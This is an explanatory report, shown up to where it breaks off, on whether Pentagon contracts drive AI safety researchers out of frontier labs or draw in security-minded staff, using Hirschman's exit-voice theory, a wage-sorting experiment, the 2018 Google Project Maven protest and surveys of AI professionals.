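# How Defense Work Affects the Recruitment and Retention of AI Safety Researchers

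## How military contracts could change who works on AI safety

Companies that train advanced AI models now supply them to the US military. Google and several other technology companies have signed agreements that allow their systems to run in classified military environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the country aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force. These companies also employ many of the researchers who try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some object to military work, and a few have resigned over it. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, left in June 2026 over Google's classified contract, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

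People disagree about how military contracts affect AI safety. The departure claim is that they drive out safety-minded researchers, leaving decisions about dangerous models to colleagues who are less likely to object. The opposing recruitment claim is that they bring in people from defense and intelligence, who expect hostile actors and routinely take precautions, and that this makes a company more careful.

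Both claims can be factually correct because they concern different people. In a single year, a company could lose ten researchers who study whether models deceive their users and hire ten people who know how to protect data centers from spies. Whether the company ended up safer would depend on how much of the lost work the new hires could do and whether managers listened to either group.

### Safety, security and the people who work on them

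AI safety researchers work mainly to find or prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. They might test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or look for signs that it behaves differently when observed. Many work at frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models.

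Most engineers who protest against military contracts don't work on AI safety. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon, worked on robotics and hardware, according to NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Her resignation is evidence of how some of OpenAI's technical staff felt about the deal, but it is not evidence that the company's safety researchers were leaving.

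Defense work means any supply of AI to armed forces or intelligence agencies, from office tools to targeting support, and people object to different parts of it. Kalinowski wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", but she objected that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and about lethal weapons that act without human authorization. Someone with her views might well stay at a lab that settled those limits before signing a defense contract, but a pacifist would leave even then.

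How much security-minded recruits could contribute to AI safety depends on how far safety and security overlap. Safety work addresses harm from the system itself, such as a model pursuing a goal its makers never intended, while security work addresses harm from hostile people, such as a thief who copies the model or a criminal who tricks it into helping with an attack. Some precautions serve both purposes, such as restricting who can copy a model's files and planning for attempts to get around the restriction, which makes it harder for a thief to steal the model and for a misbehaving model to copy itself out. But experience in guarding secrets does not teach anyone to judge whether a model's good behavior in tests will last after release. Security-minded recruits would probably help most against hostile people and against models that try to evade restrictions as a person would.

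The recruitment claim also depends on safety culture, the shared habits by which staff report hazards and managers let those reports delay or stop work. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling AI systems more intelligent than humans, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes his departure alongside those of Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell, who both worked on preparing for highly capable AI and said they could do more from outside OpenAI. None of the three cited military work among the reasons PC Gamer reports. Safety researchers were leaving OpenAI well before its classified Pentagon deal, so any count of departures after the deal has to be compared with the earlier rate.

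### Leaving or arguing

Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* describes the choice an unhappy researcher faces. The researcher can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaint, petition or protest, which he called voice. Google employees used voice in 2018 when they protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage.

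When employees quit, managers learn that something is wrong but get little idea what. Employees who speak up can explain the problem, but doing so takes time, can provoke reprisals and usually works only when many people join in. Since everyone gains from a successful protest whether or not they took part, each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Hindustan Times reported that some current and former Google employees had told the BBC that speaking publicly about the company's military work could put their careers at risk, although Google says its policies prohibit retaliation.

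Hirschman also saw that people can become less effective at pushing for change from within when leaving is easy. When a public school starts to decline and private schools are available, some of the parents best able to press for reform move their children instead, and the school declines further. Governments have used this effect deliberately, as when Castro's Cuba let opponents emigrate to get rid of them. A manager tired of arguing about military contracts has a similar reason to make it easy for objectors to leave.

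Sought-after AI researchers can easily leave a lab. In March 2026 Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research at OpenAI, announced that he was joining Anthropic, which had just refused the Pentagon's terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* counted him among the departures that followed OpenAI's deal, though he gave broader reasons, citing trusted former colleagues, Anthropic's "talent, research taste and values," and a wish to return to hands-on research. When a safety researcher makes a similar move, the lab with the military contract loses a critic, but the researcher stays in the field.

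However, a credible threat to leave can also make a complaint count for more, at least until the person carries it out. *Taking voice seriously*, written after the book's fiftieth anniversary in 2020, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but respond less in between. A star researcher with several offers can leave easily. A junior colleague whose visa or unvested shares depend on the employer is probably in the middle, able to leave only by giving something up, and managers have less reason to worry about losing that person.

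Loyalty also slows departures. Hirschman argued that members who care about an organization delay leaving and fight to save it. In a follow-up article, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, he admitted that he had treated leaving as generally easy and speaking up as a burden. He described cases in which speaking up becomes a benefit instead, because people can value taking part in a cause for its own sake. Many safety researchers joined their labs out of conviction, so some who object to military work will probably stay and argue.

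### Who takes the job, and at what price

Exit and voice concern people who already work at a lab. To see who replaces them, it helps to look at how workers sort themselves among jobs that some of them find distasteful. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, start from a simple model in which a worker accepts a job if

w − c − θ × I ≥ u

Here w is the wage, c the cost of effort, I how immoral people generally consider the job, θ (theta) how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and u the value of the worker's best alternative. The worker needs extra pay of θ × I to take the job, so someone with a θ of zero needs none. An employer who raises wages until every post is full will therefore hire the people who mind least, and the wage that just satisfies the last person to accept is more than the others needed.

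The three economists tested this in Zurich in 2017 with 240 participants. They first measured how much each person minded acting badly. Each participant privately saw a die roll and reported the number to another player. Reporting a higher number earned the participant more money, but a lie could cost the other player money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. The economists classified the 66 people who lied for gain as "immoral types" and the other 174 as "moral types."

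Groups of six then competed for work over 15 rounds, with each person naming the lowest wage they would accept. The job was to advise a client choosing among ten options, and it differed between groups only in what the adviser recommended. In some groups, the adviser recommended a harmless option. In others, the adviser had to recommend the single option that paid the client nothing and cut the malaria donation, while stating that it would save the most children.

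Moral types sought the dishonest job in 61.6% of rounds, compared with 90.6% for immoral types, and about a fifth of the moral types never sought it. The two types behaved alike toward the honest job. The dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 Swiss francs more per round than the honest version, whose wage was settling toward 2.90 francs (a franc is worth about a dollar).

Defenders of military contracts could tell a wavering safety researcher that if the work will happen anyway, a conscientious person should take the job and reduce the harm. Schneider and colleagues designed a second experiment around this argument, with 354 participants in 2023. The job was now to spread a false statement about gun deaths and to shift donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Computer players filled any post that humans refused, so refusing did not prevent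 the harm. Anyone who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the amount shifted per job from 0.60 to 0.40 francs, so a person who cared only about results had good reason to apply.

Moral types were still less willing to take the job than immoral types. They sought it in 79.4% of rounds, compared with 96.8% for immoral types, and when they did apply they asked for an average of 1.98 francs, compared with 1.13. One participant walked out and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not change the donations. If safety researchers who object to defense work react similarly, the argument that they could do more good from inside will persuade fewer of them to stay than one would expect from its logic.

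Another result from the same experiment supports the recruitment claim. Some groups did a mirror-image job that moved money toward the gun-safety charity, where workers could pay the same 0.20 francs to do more good. Workers in the gun-lobby job paid for the better action 17.2 percentage points more often than those in the charitable job. Higher pay may explain part of this gap, which shrank to 9.9 points and was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for wages. People who accept a job with a bad reputation are evidently not indifferent to the harm it does. However, across the two jobs, moral types paid for the better action in 40% of cases and immoral types in 16%, so the people who tended to avoid the gun-lobby job were also the most likely to limit the damage.

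These numbers warrant caution, partly because the participants came from a university subject pool and played for a few francs. The model also gives a job the same level of immorality for everybody, whereas people disagree about military AI. Many engineers think that equipping a democracy's armed forces is a duty. For them the term θ × I would in effect be negative, and they would take the job for less pay. This is the recruitment claim in the model's terms. The experiment offers it little support, because moral types were no keener on the charitable job than on a neutral one and the two paid about the same. Research on government hiring, which Schneider and colleagues review, is more favorable, with several studies finding that public-spirited people sort into public service.

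Outside the laboratory, the economists compared Swiss wages from 2010 to 2016 with survey ratings of how immoral each industry seemed. They expected people to rate weapons manufacture, among other industries, as immoral. In one set of industries, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived immorality was associated with 14.8% higher hourly pay. In another set, the figure was 7.4% or 9.1%, depending on who did the rating. These are correlations, and some unmeasured feature of the jobs could explain them. Money is unlikely to limit hiring at frontier labs. Mint reported that researchers with competing offers have commanded packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab with that budget will fill its posts, but it is unclear who will take them.

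### Selective exit in an invented lab

Selective exit means that people who hold one view leave at a higher rate than others, which changes the mix of views among those who stay. As an invented example, suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, 20 of whom strongly object to its military work, and 15% of staff leave in a normal year. In the year after the lab signs a contract, 15% of the others leave as usual, but 50% of the objectors do. The lab replaces everyone who left, and because candidates know about the contract, only 5% of the new hires object. The number of objectors falls from 20 to about 11 in one year.

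| | Objectors | Others | Total | Objectors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Leave within a year | 10 | 12 | 22 | 45.5% |
| Remain | 10 | 68 | 78 | 12.8% |
| New hires (average) | 1.1 | 20.9 | 22 | 5% |
| After hiring | 11.1 | 88.9 | 100 | 11.1% |

Most of the fall in objectors' share of the team comes from departures. Even if 20% of the new hires objected, as in the original team, the share would recover only to 14.4%. If the same rates continue for a second year, objectors fall to about 6.5% of the team, and in the long run to under 2%. Total departures drop from 22 in the first year to about 19 in the second and eventually to between 15 and 16, close to where they were before the contract. A few years later, turnover would look normal to an outsider because few objectors would be left to leave.

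The effect on safety depends on whether the people who object to military work are also the people who speak up about hazards, which the arithmetic leaves out. If they are, the lab has lost much of its internal opposition to risky releases. If the two attitudes are unrelated, the lab has still lost experienced staff, but the remaining team is about as cautious as before. The recruitment claim could also hold in this example with the same departures, if 8 of the 22 new hires came from military or intelligence posts and pressed for stricter controls than their predecessors did.

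### What the evidence should look like

The two claims lead to different expectations about four things that outsiders can, at least in principle, observe.

| | If military work drives safety researchers out | If it draws in security-minded staff who strengthen safety culture |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | Safety researchers leave faster after a contract than before it, and faster than at labs without one | Departures of safety researchers rise little, or capable replacements arrive quickly and stay |
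| Job offers accepted | More safety candidates refuse the lab or demand extra pay; labs that turned down the contract benefit | Acceptances hold steady or rise, especially among candidates from defense |
| New hires' backgrounds | Fewer come from safety research | More come from military, intelligence and cybersecurity posts, and they get a say over safety decisions |
| Decisions to delay releases | Fewer delays on safety grounds, because fewer people press for them | More delays or stricter release conditions, some at the insistence of security staff |

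Departures and new hires' backgrounds are not enough to show whether military contracts change who works on AI safety, since a lab can lose safety researchers and hire former intelligence officers in the same year. Data on declined job offers would be more informative, because candidates who decline do not appear in lists of resignations, but labs have little reason to publish such data.

The two claims do contradict each other about release decisions, which are also the hardest to interpret. A lab may delay releases more often because its staff are more careful or because its models are more dangerous. It may also postpone a launch for lack of computing power and give safety as the reason. A count of delays is therefore weak evidence. It would be more useful to know who raised the hazard in each case, and whether managers held the release until someone had dealt with it.

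## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's Project Maven contract with the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which gave the protesters much of what they wanted. The protest is less useful as evidence about AI safety researchers because none of its best-known participants worked on safety.

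### What Maven did and what Google supplied

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017. Its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's first task was to build software that would find vehicles and other objects in the footage. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, March 2018) revealed Google's part in the project. It reported that the Pentagon wanted to detect up to 38 categories of object and that Maven could also track individuals as they came and went from different places. The military had reportedly used Maven against the Islamic State since December 2017.

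Google said it was supplying interfaces to TensorFlow, its free machine-learning toolkit, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. Programmers can use TensorFlow to train software on images that people have labeled, until it can pick out similar objects in new footage. A spokesperson said the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only." The company also pointed out that the software was open source, so the military could have used it without Google's help, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018).

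Laura Nolan, a software engineer in Ireland, worked on a team that ran part of Google's cloud infrastructure. She told Internet Health Report (2022) that a colleague had warned her in late 2017 that her team would have to help build "air gapped" data centers. These have no connection to outside networks, so a company can use them to process classified information. When she asked why Google wanted anything so complex and expensive, he said it was for Project Maven. She also recalled plans for a screen on which an analyst could click on a house and see a timeline of its inhabitants' interactions.

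Nolan was speaking four years later, and she worked on infrastructure, so her account is probably more reliable about the data centers than about the surveillance system. The data centers are hard to reconcile with Google's description of a pilot that used free software on unclassified data. But Google also hoped to win a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), and might have wanted the data centers for that as well.

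### How the protest spread

Some engineers knew about Maven months before most of their colleagues. Nolan raised her objections with nearly every senior person she could reach. Other employees she spoke to could not believe Google was doing such work, and she felt unable to discuss it with anyone outside the company.

In late February 2018 someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list. Liz Fong-Jones, a site reliability engineer (someone who keeps large computer systems running), drew attention to it in an internal post. Many engineers feared that the military would use the technology to single out people to kill, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*. Conger and Cameron's sources said that some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning.

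Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research Group, wrote an open letter asking the company to cancel the Project Maven contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Gizmodo reported that nearly 4,000 employees had signed by mid-May, and Digital Trends reported more than 4,000 by early June. Whittaker later said that if Google had been able to do the work without internal dissent, "we would have crossed a significant line."

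Managers defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, spoke in favor of Maven at a staff meeting soon after the news broke, and later took part in sessions where speakers argued for and against it. In March the company had said it was drafting "policies and safeguards" for military uses of machine learning. Staff told Gizmodo that managers had promised an update within a few weeks, but by mid-May employees had seen no policy.

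### Who resigned, and why

In mid-May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven, and described these as the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. It did not name the employees or give their jobs. Many had written down their reasons, which colleagues collected in an internal document. Some believed that people, not algorithms, should do work that might lead to killing, or that Google should stay out of military work altogether. Several said that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less interested in objections. Google's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of disputes over diversity also contributed.

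Nolan left in June, according to Girl Geek X (2018). She had first signed the letter and argued her case internally, as most of the protesters did. Fong-Jones and Whittaker stayed longer and left because of other disputes.

| | Job at Google | Part in the protest | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura Nolan | Site reliability engineer | Signed the letter and lobbied senior staff | June 2018, over Maven |
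| Liz Fong-Jones | Site reliability engineer | Raised the alarm in an internal post | Early 2019, over how Google made strategic decisions |
| Meredith Whittaker | Head of the Open Research Group | Wrote the open letter | July 2019, after accusing Google of retaliation |
| About a dozen others | Unnamed in press reports | Resigned and recorded their reasons | Around May 2018 |

Whittaker's work came closest to AI safety. In 2017 she had co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research center at New York University that studies social effects of AI, such as bias and surveillance, rather than loss of control. The unnamed employees' reasons concerned drone warfare, trust and the conduct of managers. Some of them may have worked on safety, but nothing in their published reasons suggests it.

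As the table shows, three of the most prominent critics left within about 14 months of the letter's peak, but a count of resignations in May 2018 would have missed all of them. Only one left because of Maven. By the time Fong-Jones and Whittaker resigned, they had moved on to other campaigns and Maven was one of several grievances. If a safety researcher left a lab a year after a military contract and after several further arguments, outsiders would struggle to tell how much the contract had contributed.

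### The decision not to renew

On June 1, 2018, Greene told employees that Google would not seek another contract for Maven. It would finish the existing one, which ran into 2019 and was an 18-month deal according to the Associated Press (2018). This was a partial victory for the protesters, who had asked for immediate cancellation. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) described the company as "hoping to head off a rebellion." According to The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018), Greene gave the backlash as the reason.

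### The AI principles as first written

Six days later Pichai published seven principles for Google's work on AI, along with a list of applications that the company would not pursue. Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and business decisions. It promised not to design or deploy AI in four areas:

1. Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
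2. Weapons, and any other technology whose main purpose or use is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury.
3. Surveillance tools that collect or use information in breach of "internationally accepted norms."
4. Anything with a purpose that conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen noted for Bloomberg that this meant Google's cloud business could still win lucrative government contracts.

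It is unclear whether Google's AI principles would have prevented Maven. The software flags objects in drone video for analysts, so a lawyer could argue that its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. But if commanders used its output to choose targets, it could be said to "directly facilitate" injury. The surveillance clause does not settle the question either, because it depends on norms that the principles do not define.

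Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Maven, called the weapons pledge "really strong" but thought the surveillance clause left too much room. Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* quotes him asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Nolan, who objected more strongly, argued that no treaty sets common rules for surveillance, so powerful countries can do as they like. She also argued that Google was mainly interested in the surveillance and analysis behind a weapon, not the weapon itself. She called the clause her "last straw" and thought she could speak more freely outside the company.

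Nolan resigned after Google had agreed to let the Maven contract lapse. A lab that ends a disputed contract may still lose the people who objected to it if they decide its new principles would permit another. But some of the thousands who signed the letter may have stayed because of Google's new principles.

The principles also covered AI safety as researchers now use the term. Google promised to follow "best practices in AI safety research," to test systems in constrained environments where appropriate, and to monitor them after release. Protesters who objected to drones had helped produce a public commitment on safety. However, Google had been drafting policies since at least March, and the letter did not ask for safety research, so the case is only weak evidence that people who oppose military work also make a company more careful generally.

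An undated version of Google's *AI Principles* with the same four exclusions said that the list "may evolve." Google removed the explicit weapons pledge in February 2025.

### Signs of an effect on recruiting

The protest spread to universities from which Google recruits. In mid-May more than 90 academics in AI, ethics and computer science published a letter calling on Google to end its work on Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee, helped write the letter, which later had hundreds of signatories. It did not commit them to refuse a job or a grant, and professors who disapprove of a company may still have students who want to work there.

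Employees can also discourage applicants. One who resigned told Gizmodo, "I realised I could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google," and asked why, in that case, they should stay. Friends of current staff are often good candidates, so a company may lose some of them without learning that they considered applying.

In November 2018, Google employees also wrote an open letter against Project Dragonfly, a plan for a censored search engine in China. According to the text carried by Canal Meio, many of them had joined Google because they believed it put its values above its profits, but they no longer believed this after a year of disappointments that included Maven. The letter is evidence of what attracted these employees to Google, but the signatories still worked there, so their disillusionment had not yet led them to leave.

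These statements show that Maven damaged Google's reputation among some potential recruits, but not how many candidates turned the company down.

There is even less evidence that the contract attracted security-minded staff. Maven was a pilot, and Google withdrew before it had built much of a defense business. If Google had gone on to seek classified work, it would probably have needed to hire more people with security clearances, who could have brought the habits that the recruitment claim describes. The protest may have delayed those hires by several years.

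### Why exit and voice worked

Google changed its mind within about three months of the news reaching most staff. One explanation is that engineers were scarce and managers feared losing them. Even if everyone who resigned had signed the letter, they made up only about one in 330 signatories. Their resignations could not have harmed Google much directly, but they made it more believable that others would follow.

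The timing fits this explanation. In mid-May Gizmodo reported that the petition seemed to have done little to change the company's position, and Google announced its retreat less than three weeks after the resignations became public. However, the academics' letter and a wave of critical press coverage came in the same weeks, so the timing alone cannot show that the resignations were decisive.

Some engineers also had more specific leverage because their teams, including Nolan's, would have had to build the air-gapped systems. Several engineers posted their concerns about that task internally. A manager can more easily ignore a signature from someone in an unrelated department than an objection from the person who has to do the work.

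But scarcity alone does not explain the outcome. Nolan told Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened tech workers. That may be true of engineers in general, but leading AI researchers are among the most sought-after employees in the world, and Google signed a classified contract over their objections in 2026.

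Open discussion inside the company probably mattered more than the number of people willing to leave. Nolan's experience offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In late 2017 she and a few others complained privately to senior managers, and Google carried on with the project. After February 2018 employees could raise the same complaint on mailing lists and in internal posts, and thousands of people signed a letter. They could check the facts with colleagues, see how many agreed with them and act together. This made it easier to speak up, and Hirschman had identified the difficulty of speaking up as the main obstacle to voice.

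Free internal debate was not enough to change Google's position, and the company continued to defend Maven through March, April and the first half of May. Journalists learned of the project from people inside Google, and their reports brought in academics and campaigners. In April the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group, started its own petition urging Google, Amazon and IBM to refuse to work with the Pentagon. Open forums may have worked largely because they made it hard to keep the dispute inside the company.

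The contract's small size made it easier for Google to give up Maven. AI and Faith gives its value as $9 million, a trivial sum for the company. But Nolan believed that executives were really interested in JEDI, which she remembered as a $10 billion contract. If she was right, giving up Maven was riskier than its $9 million value suggests, because it could have offended the Pentagon, the customer for both contracts.

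In October 2018 Google decided not to bid for JEDI. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reports two reasons. The company could not be sure that the work would comply with its AI principles, and it lacked some of the required classification clearances. The first reason suggests that the protest influenced a far larger decision than the one about Maven. The second suggests that Google might have had to withdraw anyway. Conger and Cameron had noted in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services for secret data while Google did not. The protesters can therefore take some credit for the decision, but it would be wrong to conclude that they persuaded Google to give up a contract it was about to win.

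Microsoft, by contrast, kept bidding for JEDI after some of its employees published an open letter urging it to withdraw. The letter quoted a Pentagon official who said that the program was about "increasing the lethality of our department." Microsoft already had the cloud services that Google lacked, so it had more to lose by withdrawing. Because Microsoft also sought military work, a Google engineer who wanted to avoid such work could not simply move to another large cloud company. Jobs were plentiful, but many were at companies that also served the Pentagon.

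Google also faced no obvious punishment for leaving Maven. It could let the contract expire and keep selling other services to the government. By 2026 refusing the Pentagon's terms had become riskier, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon cut ties with it. Managers who might have given way to staff in 2018 would now also have to weigh that risk.

### What Google changed afterwards

In 2019 Google set up an outside council on AI ethics, partly because of the backlash over Maven, according to Fortune (2019). Employees protested the inclusion of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google soon abandoned the council. The people who had organized against Maven applied the campaign methods they had learned to other issues.

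Relations between organizers and management also deteriorated. In April 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reported that two employees, Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said the company had punished them for their activism. They had helped to organize a walkout of some 20,000 people over sexual harassment in November 2018. Google denied retaliating. Both women left in the summer of 2019.

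Laura Nolan believes that managers drew a lesson from Maven about internal communication. She told Beatrice Nolan that Google closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network, and that "it is harder to organize internally now." She left Google in June 2018, before most of these changes, and the company may have had other reasons to close old services.

Other events of 2019 support her general point. Citing leaks, Google held its weekly all-staff meetings less often and restricted them to products and strategy. It also introduced guidelines on political discussion at work. In November it fired four employees, two of whom had publicly protested about company policy, and said they had breached data-security rules. However, a settlement with the US labor regulator that autumn required Google to make clear that staff could discuss working conditions with each other and the press.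 These measures followed the walkout and the Dragonfly dispute as well as Maven, so they cannot be attributed to Maven alone.

Nitasha Tiku of WIRED offered a broader explanation, quoted in NextDraft's *Google Glass Houses*. She argued that a company must give talented people great freedom to invent products such as Gmail, but that winning government contracts requires it to issue orders and give clients what they want. If she is right, defense work could weaken safety culture even if no safety researcher resigned. Employees need some of the same freedom to report a dangerous model as to object to a drone contract, so a company that closes forums to stop protests may also lose early warnings about hazards. Recruits from military and intelligence posts might not notice the loss, because they are used to sharing information only with those who need it.

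Google returned to government security work gradually. It took part in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and Gizmodo compared the employee protest that followed with the one over Maven. After Donald Trump's election victory in 2024, Google and other technology companies rapidly expanded their military partnerships, according to Quartz (2026). When the classified contract leaked in 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest, a number that later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the 2018 figure. A Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues had not heard about the deal, and some did not know that the letter existed. The 2018 protesters had demanded an end to all military work, whereas the DeepMind researcher hoped that the remaining leverage might persuade managers "to maybe at least commit to more transparency."

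## What AI professionals say they would do

About a dozen Google employees resigned over Project Maven in 2018, but resignation counts miss people who disapproved and stayed, and people who never applied. Surveys can reach both groups. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers ran three surveys of AI specialists and software engineers about military work. Most respondents accepted some of it, but in the two surveys that covered weapons that kill without human supervision, large majorities objected to them. None of the published results separate out AI safety researchers, so they mainly show how those researchers' colleagues felt.

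### Who answered

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed people with AI skills who worked for American companies for *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). CSET drew a random sample from LinkedIn of people who listed skills such as machine learning and worked in one of six metropolitan areas, including San Francisco, New York and Seattle. It emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020, and 160 replied. Most worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees.

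CSET has published conflicting figures for this survey. In a later comparison, CSET dated it to 2019 and reported 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%. The original report's figures are more believable, because 160 replies to about 4,000 emails is a response rate of 4%, whereas 164 replies at 1.4% would require almost 12,000 emails. The 2019 date may come from two focus groups that the researchers held that November and December to refine their questions.

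RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a larger survey for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. Between December 2020 and April 2021, 1,178 engineers and other technical staff from large Silicon Valley companies, top computer science departments and defense contractors answered its questions. According to CSET's comparison, only 1.1% of the people RAND approached responded, which implies it approached about 107,000.

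In *Study Recruitment Plan*, Ryseff had hoped to recruit 500 employees each from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and wrote that he wanted to understand the recent rise in employee activism. RAND's invitation email may have put off some activists who distrusted the Pentagon, because Ryseff explained in it that the Pentagon was paying for the study and would have access to the responses, though he promised confidentiality. CSET tested for a similar problem by removing references to defense and national security from some of its invitations, and the response rate hardly changed. But that doesn't show whether the few who replied held typical views.

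The third survey had the best response rate, at 17%. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the questionnaire between mid-September and mid-October 2019. Most were academics, and a third were doctoral students, so many of them had no employer that could sign a defense contract.

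| | Respondents | Fieldwork | Responses | Response rate | What researchers asked about military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors of machine-learning papers, worldwide | September to October 2019 | 524 | 17% | Do you support other researchers working on it? |
| Aiken and colleagues | People with AI skills at US companies | March to May 2020 | 160 | 4% | Would you work on it? |
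| RAND | Engineers at technology companies and defense contractors, and graduates of top departments | December 2020 to April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | Are you comfortable with the military using it? |

It is easy to confuse whether people accept a military use of AI, whether they would help build it, and whether they would object to colleagues building it. Someone may be comfortable with the army using AI to plan deliveries but not want to build the software. Another person might refuse to build weapons but not mind if colleagues do.

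### Which uses people accept

According to CSET's summary of its survey, 38% of AI professionals were positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon, 39% were neutral and 24% were negative. Few held extreme views, and more were extremely positive than extremely negative. The Maven protest had given a very different impression, of an industry opposed to military work.

Willingness to work on a Pentagon contract depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues asked each person to imagine that their employer was considering a bid for such a contract, and randomly varied what the work would be. When it was predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the US, 86% were willing to work on it. When it was improving soldiers' effectiveness in American combat operations with augmented-reality headsets, 42% were willing, though that was only eight of 19 people. Across all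 versions, 64% were willing, and the overall gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

RAND presented scenarios that differed in how destructive the technology was, how far it was from the battlefield and how much humans supervised it, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*. Engineers became less comfortable as lethality rose and human oversight fell. In CSET's comparison, the engineers were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with uses such as auditing financial transactions, improving battlefield supply chains and intercepting unmanned weapons by force. They had significant concerns about AI that recommends lethal force to a human decision-maker, and 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. At three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade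 publication.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern among academics. They showed each respondent two of three military applications and asked whether researchers in the respondent's country should work on them. On lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without further human input, 74% were opposed and 7% in favor. On surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, 41% were opposed and 28% in favor, and on military logistics software, 14% were opposed and 44% in favor. Respondents in industry gave almost the same average answers as academics on weapons and logistics, and were somewhat more opposed to surveillance.

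Zhang and colleagues also asked about Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract. Of those asked, 59% supported the decision and 9% opposed it. The question included some employees' ethical concerns but no argument for the contract, which may have biased the answers slightly.

Many people who objected to particular military uses of AI still accepted armed force in some circumstances. ExecutiveGov reported that nearly 90% of RAND's participants thought military force would be justified to defend the US and its NATO allies against aggression. More than three-quarters of each group regarded Russia and China as serious threats. A lab could keep more of these people by ruling out unsupervised weapons than by giving up defense work altogether.

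The surveys don't match current contracts well. Respondents could judge disaster relief separately from headsets for soldiers, but a researcher at a lab that accepts "any lawful use" terms has to judge a single government contract that might cover payroll, intelligence analysis and targeting. Some will judge it by the most likely use and others by the worst one, and no survey from 2019 to 2021 shows which is more common.

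Trust probably affects whether researchers accept military work. Zhang and colleagues asked AI researchers how much they trusted various institutions to handle advanced AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Respondents who worked in the US gave the American military an average of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 in a 2018 survey. The researchers gave OpenAI 1.50 and DeepMind 1.37. In CSET's survey, more than three-quarters of respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest. Researchers with these views might accept military work when their company sets the limits and object when the Pentagon does, even if the model does the same job. However, the figures for AI professionals are from 2019 and 2020, and RAND's findings, reprinted in UNDEF's *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*, include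 low trust in leaders among tech workers.

### Avoiding a project and leaving a company

Few of CSET's respondents said they would protest or speak out publicly if their employer bid for the contract they had read about. These were the least popular options, along with resigning or threatening to resign. Overall, 36% said they would express interest in joining the project, 24% would do nothing and 20% would avoid working on it. For the battlefield contracts, avoidance was the most common answer, and some people would also have raised concerns with a superior.

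Academics were more likely to say they would resist. Zhang and colleagues asked people who opposed an application what they would do if their own organization took it up, and let them choose more than one action.

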